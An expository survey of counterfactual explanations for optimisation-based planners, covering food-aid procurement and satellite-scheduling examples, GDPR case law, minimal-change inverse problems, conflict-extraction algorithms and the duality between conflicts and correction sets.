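# Counterfactual explanations as minimal corrections: finding the cheapest changes that make a rejected plan feasible

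## Rejected plans and the questions people ask about them

Counterfactual explanation of plans is a small field between operations research and artificial intelligence. It studies how to find the smallest change to a planning system's inputs that would allow a rejected request to go through. These systems, here called planners, compute timetables, delivery routes, hospital appointments or satellite schedules by solving a mathematical model. A planner usually returns just a plan, so people whose requests are missing from it learn only that they were rejected.

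The World Food Programme, the United Nations agency for food aid, uses such a model to decide which foods to buy from which suppliers. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024) argue that it is not enough to tell a supplier that none of her products were selected. She wants to know at what price her product would enter the food basket or, if she can alter the product, how much more nutrition it would need. The answer also helps the agency, since a supplier who knows the price may decide to offer it.

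### What an optimisation model contains

Decisions are the quantities a planner may choose, such as grams of wheat from a given supplier. Parameters are the numbers somebody gives to the model beforehand: prices, nutrient contents, daily requirements. Constraints are rules that every plan must obey, and the objective is the score by which the planner compares the plans that obey them. The simplest common form, a linear model, is

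$$\min_{x}\; c^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \ge b,\quad x \ge 0.$$

Here $x$ holds the decisions, and $c$, $A$ and $b$ hold the parameters. In the food problem, $c$ contains the prices, $A$ the nutrients in each food, and $b$ the amount of each nutrient a person needs per day. A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. A feasible plan is optimal if no other feasible plan scores better. Several plans can be optimal.

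Kurtz and colleagues simplify the agency's problem to two suppliers and three foods, using rounded figures from a dataset on Syria. The ration must supply at least 2,100 kcal, 52.5 g of protein and 35 g of fat.

| Per 100 g | Beans | Rice | Wheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, Supplier 1 | 800 | 1,003 | 300 |
| Price, Supplier 2 | 1,434 | 1,336 | 500 |
| Energy (kcal) | 335 | 360 | 330 |
| Protein (g) | 20 | 7 | 12 |
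| Fat (g) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The optimal plan is to buy 1,750 g of wheat from Supplier 1, at a cost of 5,250, and nothing from Supplier 2. This is not a realistic diet, but the example is simple enough to follow the arithmetic by hand. The fat requirement is the hard one to meet, and Supplier 1's wheat is the cheapest source of fat, at 150 per gram.

### Why the solver's own steps do not help

If a human buyer had rejected Supplier 2, the supplier could ask why. A solver, the program that finds the optimal plan, might instead use the simplex method, which moves from one corner of the set of feasible plans to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour improves the score. Supplier 2 may never come up along the way, and a full record of the steps would not show what the supplier lacks. Kurtz and colleagues also think the model and the solution methods are too difficult to explain to a non-expert.

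The steps a solver takes can also vary between runs. In *Why Not?*, a paper on scheduling Earth-observation satellites, Khan (2026) lists as one fault of existing explanation tools that their explanations can change when the solver is rerun with a different random seed. The claim that a plan is feasible and that no feasible plan beats it is about the model, so it stays the same across runs. Anyone with the model can check it by solving again, which makes it a better basis for an explanation than the history of one run.

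People who lose out under a plan may fully understand it and still object. Boston's public schools had a plan, computed by optimisation, that would have saved an additional $12 million a year and cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%. It would also have changed the start times of 85% of the schools. Some school communities protested loudly, and the authority dropped it. Kurtz and colleagues cite the case to show that people affected by a plan need explanations. The case also shows a limit of explanations, which do not by themselves reduce the burden a plan places on people.

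### Three questions

Khan sorts operators' questions into three kinds: why the schedule includes a request, why it excludes one, and what would make a rejected request schedulable. Supplier 2 could ask all three kinds of question about the food model.

A user might ask why the basket consists of Supplier 1's wheat. The answer is that the fat requirement is binding (the plan meets it with nothing to spare) and no other product on offer supplies fat as cheaply. This answer describes the present model and plan.

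Suppose she asks why the basket does not contain 100 g of beans and 250 g of rice. To answer, one adds these amounts to the model as a constraint, leaves the parameters unchanged, and solves again. The cheapest plan that includes them costs 9,686.5, since the two products provide only 2.25 g of fat for 4,774 and wheat must still cover nearly all the rest. The basket omits them because they would raise its cost by 4,436.5.

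Finding what would have to change means treating the parameters themselves as unknowns. If Supplier 2 can change only her prices, her beans and rice must supply fat as cheaply as the wheat does, which Kurtz and colleagues calculated to mean 150 for beans and 75 for rice. Even these enormous cuts do not guarantee a sale, because at exactly those prices her basket only ties with the old one. When the researchers solved the model again, the solver still bought 1,750 g of wheat from Supplier 1. The literature calls such a change a weak counterfactual because only some of the optimal plans grant the request; under a strong counterfactual, all of them do. If she had asked only to sell something, a wheat price just under 300 would have been enough, so the change required depends a good deal on how the request is worded.

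The phrase "what if" causes some confusion because Khan uses it for the third question, while Kurtz and colleagues use "what-if scenario analysis" for the calculation that answers the second. That calculation might, for example, force a health centre into the plan and measure how much worse everyone else's access becomes. They recommend offering both, because the forced calculation is usually much easier.

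People tend to ask the second question and hope for an answer to the third. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Discrete Optimization*, a thesis on models with whole-number decisions, Korikov (2022) gives the example of a car factory manager who asks why the brake order will not be finished before next week. The answer is that it would have been if its priority had been at least two levels higher. The manager can then raise the priority, compute a new schedule and see how the other orders are affected. Researchers in AI planning call the manager's question contrastive because it compares the actual plan with another one. The answer is counterfactual because it describes inputs that differ from the real ones.

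### Two ways a request can fail

Adding the request to the model and solving again also sorts rejections into two kinds. In the first, the enlarged model has no solution. The full version of the food model fixes salt at exactly 5 g per ration, so a supplier who wants the agency to buy 10 g from her would be rejected even if she gave the salt away, because prices appear only in the objective and the salt rule is a constraint. Khan's satellites provide a less artificial case. A spacecraft that photographs a target must later pass a ground station to send the data down. If no such pass follows the only opportunity to take the picture, no schedule can contain the order, however high its priority. For these rejections Khan reports a minimal infeasible subset, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but can once any one of them is removed.

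In the second kind, some feasible plan includes the request, but the planner chooses another because it scores better. Supplier 2's beans and the brake order are examples. Here Khan reports which orders would drop out of the schedule if the operator insisted, and how much value the schedule would lose.

A rejected plan may be infeasible, or it may be feasible but rank below the plan the planner chose. Changing prices or priorities can help only in the second case. If the plan is infeasible, some constraint has to be relaxed, such as a limit, a capacity or a deadline. Even then, the planner may not choose it. For example, a new ground-station contact could make a satellite order possible, but the planner may still pass it over for more valuable orders. Making a rejected plan possible and making it the planner's choice are therefore separate aims, and the second is usually much harder to compute.

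Occasionally a rejection belongs to neither kind. In the full Syria data, with five suppliers, the optimal basket contains 263.3 g of wheat from Supplier 1 and nothing from Supplier 3. Both quote the same wheat price, 300, and the model assigns wheat the same nutrients whoever sells it, so a basket with Supplier 3's wheat would have been equally good. Supplier 3 was rejected because of a tie, which no change of parameters explains. Kurtz and colleagues suggest that in such cases the planner's owner should give reasons from outside the model.

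### From loan decisions to schedules

The idea of answering with a changed input came from the debate about automated decisions on individuals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the widely repeated example of a bank that refused you a loan because your income was £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. In its general form, the explanation states that a system returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those variables had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. They call the result of this smallest change the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy.

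Wachter and colleagues wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. None of these uses requires looking inside the system, which made the approach attractive because a modern classifier may have millions of internal variables. They also saw that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since a person may be unable to make it, and that several different counterfactuals may help her more than the nearest one alone. They left open how to measure the distance between possible worlds.

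In 2021, Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck applied counterfactual explanations to optimisation models in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*. (The GDPR is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.) Earlier work on explaining such models had mostly dealt with infeasibility. In their example, a scheduling system gives a patient an appointment three months away, and she asks why she cannot come next month. The explanation is that her acuity, a score for medical urgency, was 3, and with a 5 she would have had the earlier date. She can accept that, seek a second opinion on her score, or object to the use of such scores. All of this assumes that she knows and understands her score.

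Counterfactual explanations are harder to apply to appointments than to credit scores, because a credit score depends on the applicant's own data and a fixed formula, whereas an appointment depends on all the other patients who want the same slots. Korikov and colleagues therefore allowed only the questioner's own parameter to change, partly to keep other people's data private. They also required that the parameter appear only in the objective and that some feasible plan grant the request. These restrictions make the problem tractable, but they exclude the first kind of rejection, in which no feasible plan grants the request. For example, changing a patient's acuity score cannot help if the clinic has no slot next month. Kurtz and colleagues later loosened the restrictions by letting constraint parameters change in linear models. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*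 (2025) does the same for models with whole-number decisions, though its algorithms for this only work when a single constraint may change.

### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that it does, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that a person in her position may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles by which the system used her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step satisfies this duty. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently clear to tell the customer how far a variation in her personal data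 would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. But the Court offered this as one acceptable way to comply in a case about profiling, not as a requirement.

Whether the ruling applies to a planner depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A satellite order or a factory's brake order involves nobody's personal data in the relevant sense. A patient whose appointment no human reviews has a much better claim. Article 22 applies whether or not the planner counts as artificial intelligence, which would be hard to settle. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written for the separate AI Act, list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques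 but later exclude systems that only speed up established optimisation methods.

The closest case to a court ruling on a planner involves Uber's drivers. Uber's "batched matching" groups nearby drivers and passengers and, according to the compliance firm ComplyCloud, determines the optimal match. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that a Dutch court decided in 2021 that the drivers had not shown that the matching had a legal or significant effect on them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's summary, *Uber / Drivers*, it required Uber to provide information complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it.

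Such a driver could still get only limited help from the 2025 ruling. The Court of Justice referred to variations in the person's own data, which suits decisions based on a patient's acuity score or a driver's rating. But a driver who missed a ride because another car was closer would need to hear about other people's data, and a patient who found the clinic full would need to hear about capacity. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the procedure the Court set for cases involving other people's data. A company that believes the explanation would reveal protected data of third parties must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

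## The inverse problem: which settings may change, and what counts as success

Satellite operators set some of their planner's limits and can change them. Khan's third question is how changing those limits could make a rejected order schedulable. Answering it requires a precise model of the planner, a list of the numbers the operator may change, and a test of whether a change has worked.

### Khan's scheduling model

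The planner that Khan describes receives a list of imaging orders and two kinds of time window. During an imaging pass, a satellite can photograph a target as it flies over. During a downlink pass, it can send data to a ground station. Every decision is a variable equal to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). For example, $y_p$ is 1 if a satellite takes pictures on imaging pass $p$, $d_q$ is 1 if it uses downlink pass $q$, and $a_o$ is 1 if order $o$ is in the schedule.

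Each order gets at most one imaging pass. Two passes of the same satellite exclude each other if they overlap or leave too little time to turn from one target to the next. An imaging pass also needs a later contact:

$$y_p \le \sum_{q \in Q(p)} d_q,$$

where $Q(p)$ is the set of contacts the same satellite has after pass $p$. If there are none, the right-hand side is 0 and $y_p$ must be 0 too. Finally, the data on board must fit into the memory after every pass $k$:

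$$0 \le s_0 + \sum_{j \le k} r_j \le C.$$

Here $s_0$ is the amount stored at the start, $C$ is the capacity, and $r_j$ is the amount pass $j$ adds, which is positive for pictures and negative for a contact.

Before building the model, the planner removes passes after an order's deadline, passes with a cloud forecast above a hard limit, and passes during which the satellite or the ground station is unavailable, so these rules never apply to them.

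Among the schedules that remain possible, the planner picks the one with the highest score. Each scheduled order adds its value times a weight $W(P) = 1 + \alpha(P-1)$, where $P$ is the order's priority and $\alpha$ sets how much priority counts. Smaller terms add a bonus for each scheduled order and subtract for ground contacts, cloud risk and slow delivery.

### The cheapest change

Let $\theta$ be the list of numbers the operator can adjust and $\theta^0$ their present values. For a rejected order A, the problem is

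$$\min_{\Delta}\; \sum_i w_i(|\Delta_i|) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(\theta^0 + \Delta) \text{ is feasible with } a_A = 1, \quad \theta^0 + \Delta \in \mathcal{H}.$$

The list $\Delta$ has one entry for each adjustable parameter. $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which parameter $i$ moves, and 0 means that the operator leaves it alone. The bars give the size of the change without its sign, and the function $w_i$ turns that size into a cost. $M(\theta^0+\Delta)$ is the scheduling model, rebuilt with the new numbers, and $a_A = 1$ puts order A into the schedule by force. $\mathcal{H}$ is the change space, the set of values the adjustable parameters may take. (Khan uses one letter both for the adjustable parameters and for the allowed changes; the separate $\mathcal{H}$ follows Kurtz and colleagues.)

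This is an inverse problem because part of the result is given and the numbers are unknown. The solver must also find a schedule that works after the change. The schedule must include order A and break no rule, but it need not be a good one, and other orders may be dropped to make room.

The search must not be able to change the request itself. *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (Dev Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan, 2022) splits a problem into background constraints, which nobody may relax, and user constraints, which the algorithm may. In its example, a shopper wants a Lenovo laptop with at least a 15-inch screen, 512 MB of memory and ten hours of battery life. The only match costs $2,616.99, so she asks for one at no more than $2,000. The method makes this price limit a background constraint before the search starts, because the algorithm could otherwise restore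 feasibility by relaxing it. The algorithm then finds that such a laptop exists if she accepts 2.2 hours of battery life. In Khan's problem, the condition $a_A = 1$ likewise keeps the request fixed.

### Which numbers belong in the change space

Khan lets the operator adjust four kinds of parameter. The cloud limit can rise above 20%, which increases the risk of a useless picture. A ground station can offer an additional contact if its operators agree. The storage margin, which is memory kept empty for safety, can shrink. The order's priority can go up. Khan treats loosening the cloud limit as a minor change and adding a contact as a major one, because the contact requires negotiation with outsiders and may push another mission off the antenna.

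Everything else stays fixed, including the orbits, the times of the passes, the size of an image, the speed of the radio link and the capacity of the memory. The mathematics doesn't distinguish these numbers from the adjustable ones. If image size were adjustable, the smallest correction that fits a 1.8 GB image into 1.6 GB of free storage might be to change the image size to 1.6 GB in the model. The model would then have a feasible schedule, but the real satellite would run out of memory. The cloud limit and the margin are adjustable because they record decisions. If the forecast is 28% cloud, someone can raise the 20% limit but can't lower the forecast. Raising the limit doesn't make the sky clearer, so the change carries a penalty.

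Whether a setting can be changed can depend on who is asking, and when. Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020), in *Automatic Repair of Convex Optimization Problems*, look for the smallest parameter change that makes an unsolvable model solvable, for a broad class of models that includes linear ones. In one example, a spacecraft with a mass of 12, 200 units of fuel and a maximum thrust of 50 cannot land by the required time. The researchers let these three numbers and the thruster's tilt limit vary, but keep gravity, the starting position and the landing time fixed. Their method lowers the mass to 9.03, raises the fuel to 271.35 and the maximum thrust to 67.16, and leaves the tilt limit unchanged. They also rule out any mass below 9 by giving it an infinite penalty, which is another way to define a change space. An engineer can use this answer while designing the spacecraft, but once it is flying,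 its mass and thrust limit are as fixed for the operator as gravity. For the same reason, some of Khan's tests made rejected orders schedulable by adding storage capacity, which confirms a diagnosis but would be poor advice for a satellite in orbit.

Someone has to decide which settings may change, and the correction found is minimal only among the changes they allow. Khan lists the changeable settings in advance. In the food-basket problem, Kurtz and colleagues let each supplier set the bounds on her own prices and nutrient contents, since she knows how far they can change. Chen, Constante-Flores and Li (2023), in *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models*, leave much of the decision to GPT-4, the language model behind their chatbot OptiChat. Their prompts give examples, such as that a company can expand a storage vessel but cannot change the number of hours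 in a day. OptiChat also avoids recommending changes to numbers that multiply a decision variable, because most of them describe physical properties and changing them makes the problem much harder to solve. Users who insist can still change these numbers after a warning.

Two of Khan's adjustable parameters, the storage margin and the cloud limit, are missing from the rules of the scheduling model. To include a storage margin $m$, one replaces the capacity $C$ with $C - m$ on the right-hand side of the storage rule. The cloud limit is harder to include because the planner removes cloudy passes before building the model, so a solver working on the finished model cannot restore them. One can either rebuild the model for each limit one wants to try, or keep the cloudy passes and write the limit as a rule, $c_p\, y_p \le L$, where $c_p$ is the forecast cloud for pass $p$ and $L$ is the limit.

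The problem must also specify how widely each change applies. In Khan's sample answer, the operator relaxes the cloud limit from 20% to 28% for one pass. Relaxing it for every pass would be a larger concession and could let other cloudy pictures into the schedule.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two satellites and two orders. Order A has value 3 and priority 1, and each satellite has one chance to photograph A's target.

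- Satellite 1 passes over the target in window 1. It has plenty of free storage, but the forecast is 28% cloud against a limit of 20%, and the satellite has no ground contact afterwards.
- Satellite 2 passes over the target in window 2 and has a contact later. It has 2.6 GB free, of which the operator keeps 1.0 GB as a safety margin. That leaves 1.6 GB, and A's image needs 1.8 GB.

Window 2 overlaps the only window for order B, which has value 6, priority 1 and a smaller image that fits. The two cloud percentages and the figures of 1.6 GB and 1.8 GB are Khan's, and the rest of the example is invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the planner maximises the sum of value times priority, which is Khan's score with $\alpha = 1$ and without the smaller terms. It schedules B for a score of 6 and rejects A.

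| Adjustable parameter | Now | Allowed change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud limit for window 1 | 20% | up by at most 20 points | 1 per point |
| Storage margin on satellite 2 | 1.0 GB | down by at most 0.5 GB | 10 per 0.1 GB |
| Contact for satellite 1 after window 1 | none | one extra contact | 50 |
| Priority of order A | 1 | up, in whole levels | 15 per level |

To use window 1, the operator has to raise the cloud limit by 8 points, at a cost of 8, and add the contact, at a cost of 50, for a total of 58. Both changes are needed because the satellite would not take the picture without the higher limit, and the picture would not reach the ground without the contact.

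To use window 2, the operator cuts the margin from 1.0 GB to 0.8 GB. This raises usable storage to 1.8 GB, exactly what A needs, at a cost of 20. Satellite 2 cannot photograph both targets, so the plan must drop B, which the condition $a_A = 1$ permits.

Write $\delta_{\text{cloud}}$ for the points added to the cloud limit, $\delta_{\text{margin}}$ for the gigabytes taken from the margin, $g$ for the extra contact (1 or 0) and $\delta_{\text{prio}}$ for the levels added to A's priority. The total cost is

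$$\delta_{\text{cloud}} + 100\,\delta_{\text{margin}} + 50\,g + 15\,\delta_{\text{prio}},$$

and a schedule with A exists exactly when

$$\left(\delta_{\text{cloud}} \ge 8 \text{ and } g = 1\right) \quad \text{or} \quad \delta_{\text{margin}} \ge 0.2.$$

The cheapest correction is therefore to cut the margin, for 20.

### Possible, or chosen

Raising A's priority by one level would cost only 15, less than either route, but $\delta_{\text{prio}}$ is missing from the condition above because priority affects the score and none of the rules. Even at priority 200, no feasible schedule would contain A. So as long as priority changes have a positive cost, a minimum-cost correction never includes one, because the remaining changes would work just as well without it at a lower cost.

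Khan nevertheless lists priority among the adjustable parameters, as a way to make an order more competitive. But orders compete only when the planner can leave one out, and the condition $a_A = 1$ removes that option. Under the same condition, if an order already fits but was rejected in favor of better-scoring ones, the minimal correction is to change nothing, and the planner still rejects it. This was the case for two of the ten orders in Khan's test.

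Order A also has this problem once the operator has cut the margin. A planner that is free to choose still schedules B, for a score of 6, and if the operator insists on A, the score drops to 3. The route through window 1 has a higher total cost but leaves room for both orders, for a score of 9. The costs $w_i$ measure only changes to the parameters, so losing B doesn't affect which correction has the minimum cost.

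As a safeguard, Khan solves the full model again with A forced in and accepts a correction only if the score is above a threshold the operator sets. With a threshold of 6, the margin cut fails and the changes to window 1 pass. However, this check comes after the search, so the operator learns that the margin cut for 20 is not good enough, but not that the changes to window 1 for 58 are.

Kurtz and colleagues build a limit of this kind into the search and call the result a relative counterfactual. This is a parameter change after which some feasible plan has the requested property and an objective value at most a chosen multiple of the present optimum. In a problem that maximises a score, the limit becomes a minimum score. If the schedule must score more than 6 and all priorities stay as they are, the search finds the correction that totals 58 directly. The priorities must stay fixed because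 otherwise the operator could cut the margin and raise A's priority to 3, for a total of 50. The schedule would then score 9, although the satellites would do exactly what they did when it scored 3.

### The general form

The satellite problem is one case of a more general one. In the version by Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, the planner minimises $\hat c^{\top}x$ subject to $\hat A x \ge \hat b$ and $x \in \mathcal{X}$. The hats mark present values, and $\mathcal{X}$ holds the rules that never change. The requested property is a set $\mathcal{D}$ containing every plan that has it. The problem is then

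$$\inf\; \|(\hat c, \hat A, \hat b) - (c, A, b)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{z \in \mathcal{X}:\, Az \ge b} c^{\top} z, \quad x \in \mathcal{D}, \quad (c,A,b) \in \mathcal{H}.$$

The double bars measure the distance between the new and old parameters, $\inf$ means the lowest value this distance can approach, and $\arg\min$ denotes the set of optimal plans under the new parameters. In the example, a health authority chooses where to open facilities, and a district that gets none asks how much demand would have to change. The requested property is that the planner opens at least one facility in the district. The change space lets each customer's demand take any value between 0 and a given upper bound.

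Khan's problem uses weighted costs instead of the distance. The larger difference is that it requires the plan only to be feasible, whereas the general problem requires it to be optimal. Kurtz and colleagues connect the two through what they call feasibility analysis. If a model has no feasible plan, letting $\mathcal{D}$ contain every plan reduces the general problem to finding the smallest change that makes some plan feasible. Khan's problem is a feasibility analysis of a model whose rules already include $a_A = 1$.

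The result depends on where the request is written. If $a_A = 1$ is a rule of the model, the planner must accept A, and a correction costing 20 is enough. If it is the requested property, the planner can still reject A, and the same correction fails because B still scores higher.

The requested property can be much broader than the presence of one order. In an example from Kurtz and colleagues, a supplier wants to sell at least 5% more than now. The change space can also include limits on combinations of changes, as well as a range for each setting. An operator might accept either a cloudier picture or a thinner margin, for instance, but not the extreme of both. Widening the change space or loosening the request may make the minimal correction smaller, but never larger.

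*Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* distinguishes four typical change spaces, which allow changes to the objective's parameters, the constraints' parameters, only the constraints' right-hand sides, or all parameters. In the worked example, A's priority belongs to the objective. The other three settings can all be right-hand sides: the storage bound $C - m$, the cloud limit $L$, and a limit of 0 or 1 on the use of the extra contact. Chen and colleagues note that changing only right-hand sides keeps the search for a feasible plan about as easy as the original planning problem.

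### When no correction exists

Suppose the operator lets the margin shrink by at most 0.1 GB and the ground station has no free slot. Window 2 then has only 1.7 GB for a 1.8 GB image, and window 1 still has no contact after it, so no allowed change gets A into the schedule. A larger budget would not help, because the allowed ranges of the parameters exclude A whatever the changes cost.

To check whether any allowed setting makes A feasible, it is enough to solve the problem once with A required and every adjustable limit at its loosest allowed value. If that fails, every other allowed setting fails too, since loosening a limit never makes a feasible schedule infeasible. The algorithm of Dev Gupta and colleagues begins in a similar way, with each user constraint in its most relaxed form, and then tightens the constraints one after another for as long as a solution remains. This test does not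 work for the stricter aim of making the planner choose A, because looser limits may also make new competitors feasible.

Korikov and colleagues say there is no meaningful explanation when no feasible plan grants the request. That is reasonable in their setting, where only a weight in the objective may change and no value of it could help. An operator who can change limits learns more from being told that no correction exists, because this proves that no combination of the allowed changes works in this model. The proof requires an exact solver. The repair method of Barratt and colleagues and the decision-tree method of Goerigk and colleagues are heuristics, fast procedures that may find nothing even when a correction exists.

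Sometimes corrections exist, but none of them is the cheapest. Barratt and colleagues give the example of a model with the single rule $\theta x = 1$, where the cost of changing $\theta$ from 0 is $\theta^2$. The rule cannot hold at $\theta = 0$ but can hold at any other value. Changing $\theta$ to 0.1 has a cost of 0.01, changing it to 0.01 has a cost of 0.0001, and there is always a smaller nonzero change with a lower cost. Partly for this reason, *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* lets parameters move only in discrete steps. An operator who changes the cloud limit by whole points and the margin by tenths of a gigabyte avoids the problem in the same way.

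If no correction exists, the operator can repeat the calculation without the adjustable limits. If A still does not fit, the fixed rules exclude it, perhaps because no satellite passes over the target before the deadline, and the operator can turn the order down for good. If A does fit, the obstacle is how far this operator may change the limits, and somebody else may be able to change them further. In the narrowed example, A fits without those limits, so the operator could ask whoever is responsible for the margin to release another 0.1 GB. The operator could also ask whether the customer would accept a smaller image of 1.7 GB, since the customer may be able to change the image size, which the operator cannot.

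## From the constraints that block a plan to the changes that free it

With two satellites and four adjustable parameters, an operator can work out by hand how to free order A. A real planning model may have thousands of constraints, most of them irrelevant to any one rejection. Software can narrow the search by extracting a conflict, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but can once any one is dropped. A conflict is also called a minimal infeasible subset, an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a minimal unsatisfiable subset or a minimal conflict, depending on the field.

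A conflict explains why a plan is impossible, but the operator wants to know what changes would make it possible. It is easy to make mistakes when working out those changes from the conflict.

### The two conflicts behind order A

Three constraints of the satellite example matter for A:

- $c$, the cloud limit, which closes window 1;
- $k$, the missing contact, which also closes window 1;
- $m$, the storage margin, which closes window 2.

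All other rules are background that nobody may remove, including the rule that the schedule must contain A.

The set $\{c, m\}$ is a conflict, since the cloud limit closes one window and the margin closes the other. The set $\{k, m\}$ is a conflict for the same reason. The pair $\{c, k\}$ is not, because satellite 2 could take the picture if it kept no margin. All three constraints together are infeasible too, but they are not a conflict because dropping either $c$ or $k$ still leaves no schedule with A.

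Whether a set is a conflict depends only on the background and the constraints in the set. Dropping $c$ from $\{c, m\}$ makes a schedule possible only because $k$ is not in the set. The full model also includes $k$, so dropping $c$ alone does not make a schedule possible there.

### The deletion algorithm

Khan extracts conflicts with the deletion algorithm, which Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, traces back to 1989. The algorithm starts from the whole infeasible model, removes one constraint at a time, and uses the solver to check whether any feasible plan now exists. If none does, the infeasibility does not depend on that constraint, and the algorithm leaves it out permanently. Otherwise, it puts the constraint back. The algorithm doesn't use the objective, because each test checks only whether a plan exists.

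In the example, testing $c$, then $k$, then $m$ goes as follows.

| Taken out | Still in force | Does a schedule with A exist? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | $k$, $m$ | No | $c$ stays out |
| $k$ | $m$ | Yes, in window 1 | $k$ goes back |
| $m$ | $k$ | Yes, in window 2 | $m$ goes back |

The algorithm returns $\{k, m\}$, and its result is always irreducible. It puts a constraint back only when the model without it has a feasible plan. Later steps only remove constraints, so the final set without that constraint also has a feasible plan.

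Had the algorithm tested $k$ first, it would have dropped $k$ and returned $\{c, m\}$. The algorithm returns exactly one conflict, however many there are, and which one it returns depends on the testing order. According to Chinneck, it returns the conflict whose first member appears latest in the list.

The algorithm needs one feasibility test per constraint. In linear models the tests are quick, because each differs little from the one before and the solver can start from its previous result. Chinneck calls the method very slow for models with whole-number decisions, where every test may require a complete search. Some of these searches may not finish, so the usual remedy is to set a time limit, keep any constraint whose test exceeds it, and mark that constraint as dubious. The remaining set is still infeasible, but it may include constraints that don't contribute to the conflict.

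*QUICKXPLAIN* (Junker, 2004) lets users rank the constraints by importance and tests them in an order that yields a conflict containing the most important ones. If the operator ranks the cloud limit above the contact, for example, she gets $\{c, m\}$. The algorithm also reduces the number of tests by dividing the constraints into halves and testing many of them at once. In a model with 128 constraints whose only conflict has two members, the deletion algorithm makes 128 tests. If both members lie in the same half, QUICKXPLAIN can discard the other 64 constraints with a single test. For a small conflict in a large model, its number of tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

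Neither algorithm looks for the smallest conflict. The deletion algorithm guarantees only that no member of its result can be dropped, although Khan describes that result as the smallest set of rules that makes an order impossible. Finding the smallest conflict is much harder. In *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti (2026) tried it on 30 competition models, each with at most 1,000 removable elements. He found a conflict as small as his lower bound, which proves that it is the smallest, for only about half of them. The smallest conflict is seldom much shorter than the one a solver returns. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025) turn conflicts into graphs of reasons for the user in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*. Fischetti reports that in their tests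 the smallest conflict was more than two constraints shorter than the solver's in just 7% of cases, and that finding it took about 10,000 times as long.

All these methods rely on the solver to determine correctly whether a plan exists. Solvers round numbers, and on one of Fischetti's models the competition's checker accepted a set of constraints as conflicting that turned out to be feasible in exact arithmetic.

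### Why fixing one conflict may change nothing

Suppose the operator receives only the conflict $\{c, m\}$. Raising the cloud limit by 8 points costs 8 and cutting the margin costs 20, so she raises the cloud limit. She has accepted cloudier pictures, but the planner still rejects A because the other conflict, $\{k, m\}$, remains. Satellite 1 could now take the picture but could not send it down.

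In *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, Liffiton and Sakallah compare this to explaining why a sieve leaks by pointing to one hole, even though plugging that hole would leave the others open.

One can repeat the procedure, finding and repairing one conflict at a time until the model is feasible. Chinneck describes this cycle as the standard way to use conflicts. The resulting changes may cost more than necessary, because the cycle never reconsiders an earlier repair. After raising the cloud limit for 8, the operator would receive $\{k, m\}$ and choose between a contact for 50 and the margin for 20. If she cuts the margin, the total is 28, although the margin alone would have been enough. She could bring the total down to 20 by checking at the end whether any change can be undone. But if she had chosen the contact, for example because the margin seemed untouchable,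 neither change could be undone on its own and the total would be 58.

### The duality between conflicts and corrections

To free A, the operator has to break every conflict. A correction set is a set of constraints whose removal makes the model feasible, where removing only some of them is not enough. The example has two, $\{m\}$ and $\{c, k\}$. The margin is in both conflicts, so removing it breaks both. If the margin stays, the operator has to remove both $c$ and $k$, one for each conflict.

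A set that shares at least one element with every set in a collection is a hitting set of that collection. It is minimal if no element can be left out. Liffiton and Sakallah state the relationship in two parts:

- a set of constraints is a correction set exactly when it is a minimal hitting set of the conflicts;
- a set of constraints is a conflict exactly when it is a minimal hitting set of the correction sets.

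The first part holds because every infeasible set of constraints contains at least one conflict. The model therefore becomes feasible exactly when at least one constraint has been removed from each conflict.

For the second part, suppose some constraints stay in force. If some correction set has no member among them, a plan exists, because removing that correction set alone makes a plan possible. Conversely, if they can all hold together, one can keep adding constraints until no more fit, and the constraints left out form a correction set that shares no member with the original ones. A set of constraints is therefore infeasible exactly when it includes a member of every correction set. In the example, such a set must include $m$ and at least one of $c$ and $k$, so the minimal infeasible sets are the two conflicts, $\{m, c\}$ and $\{m, k\}$.

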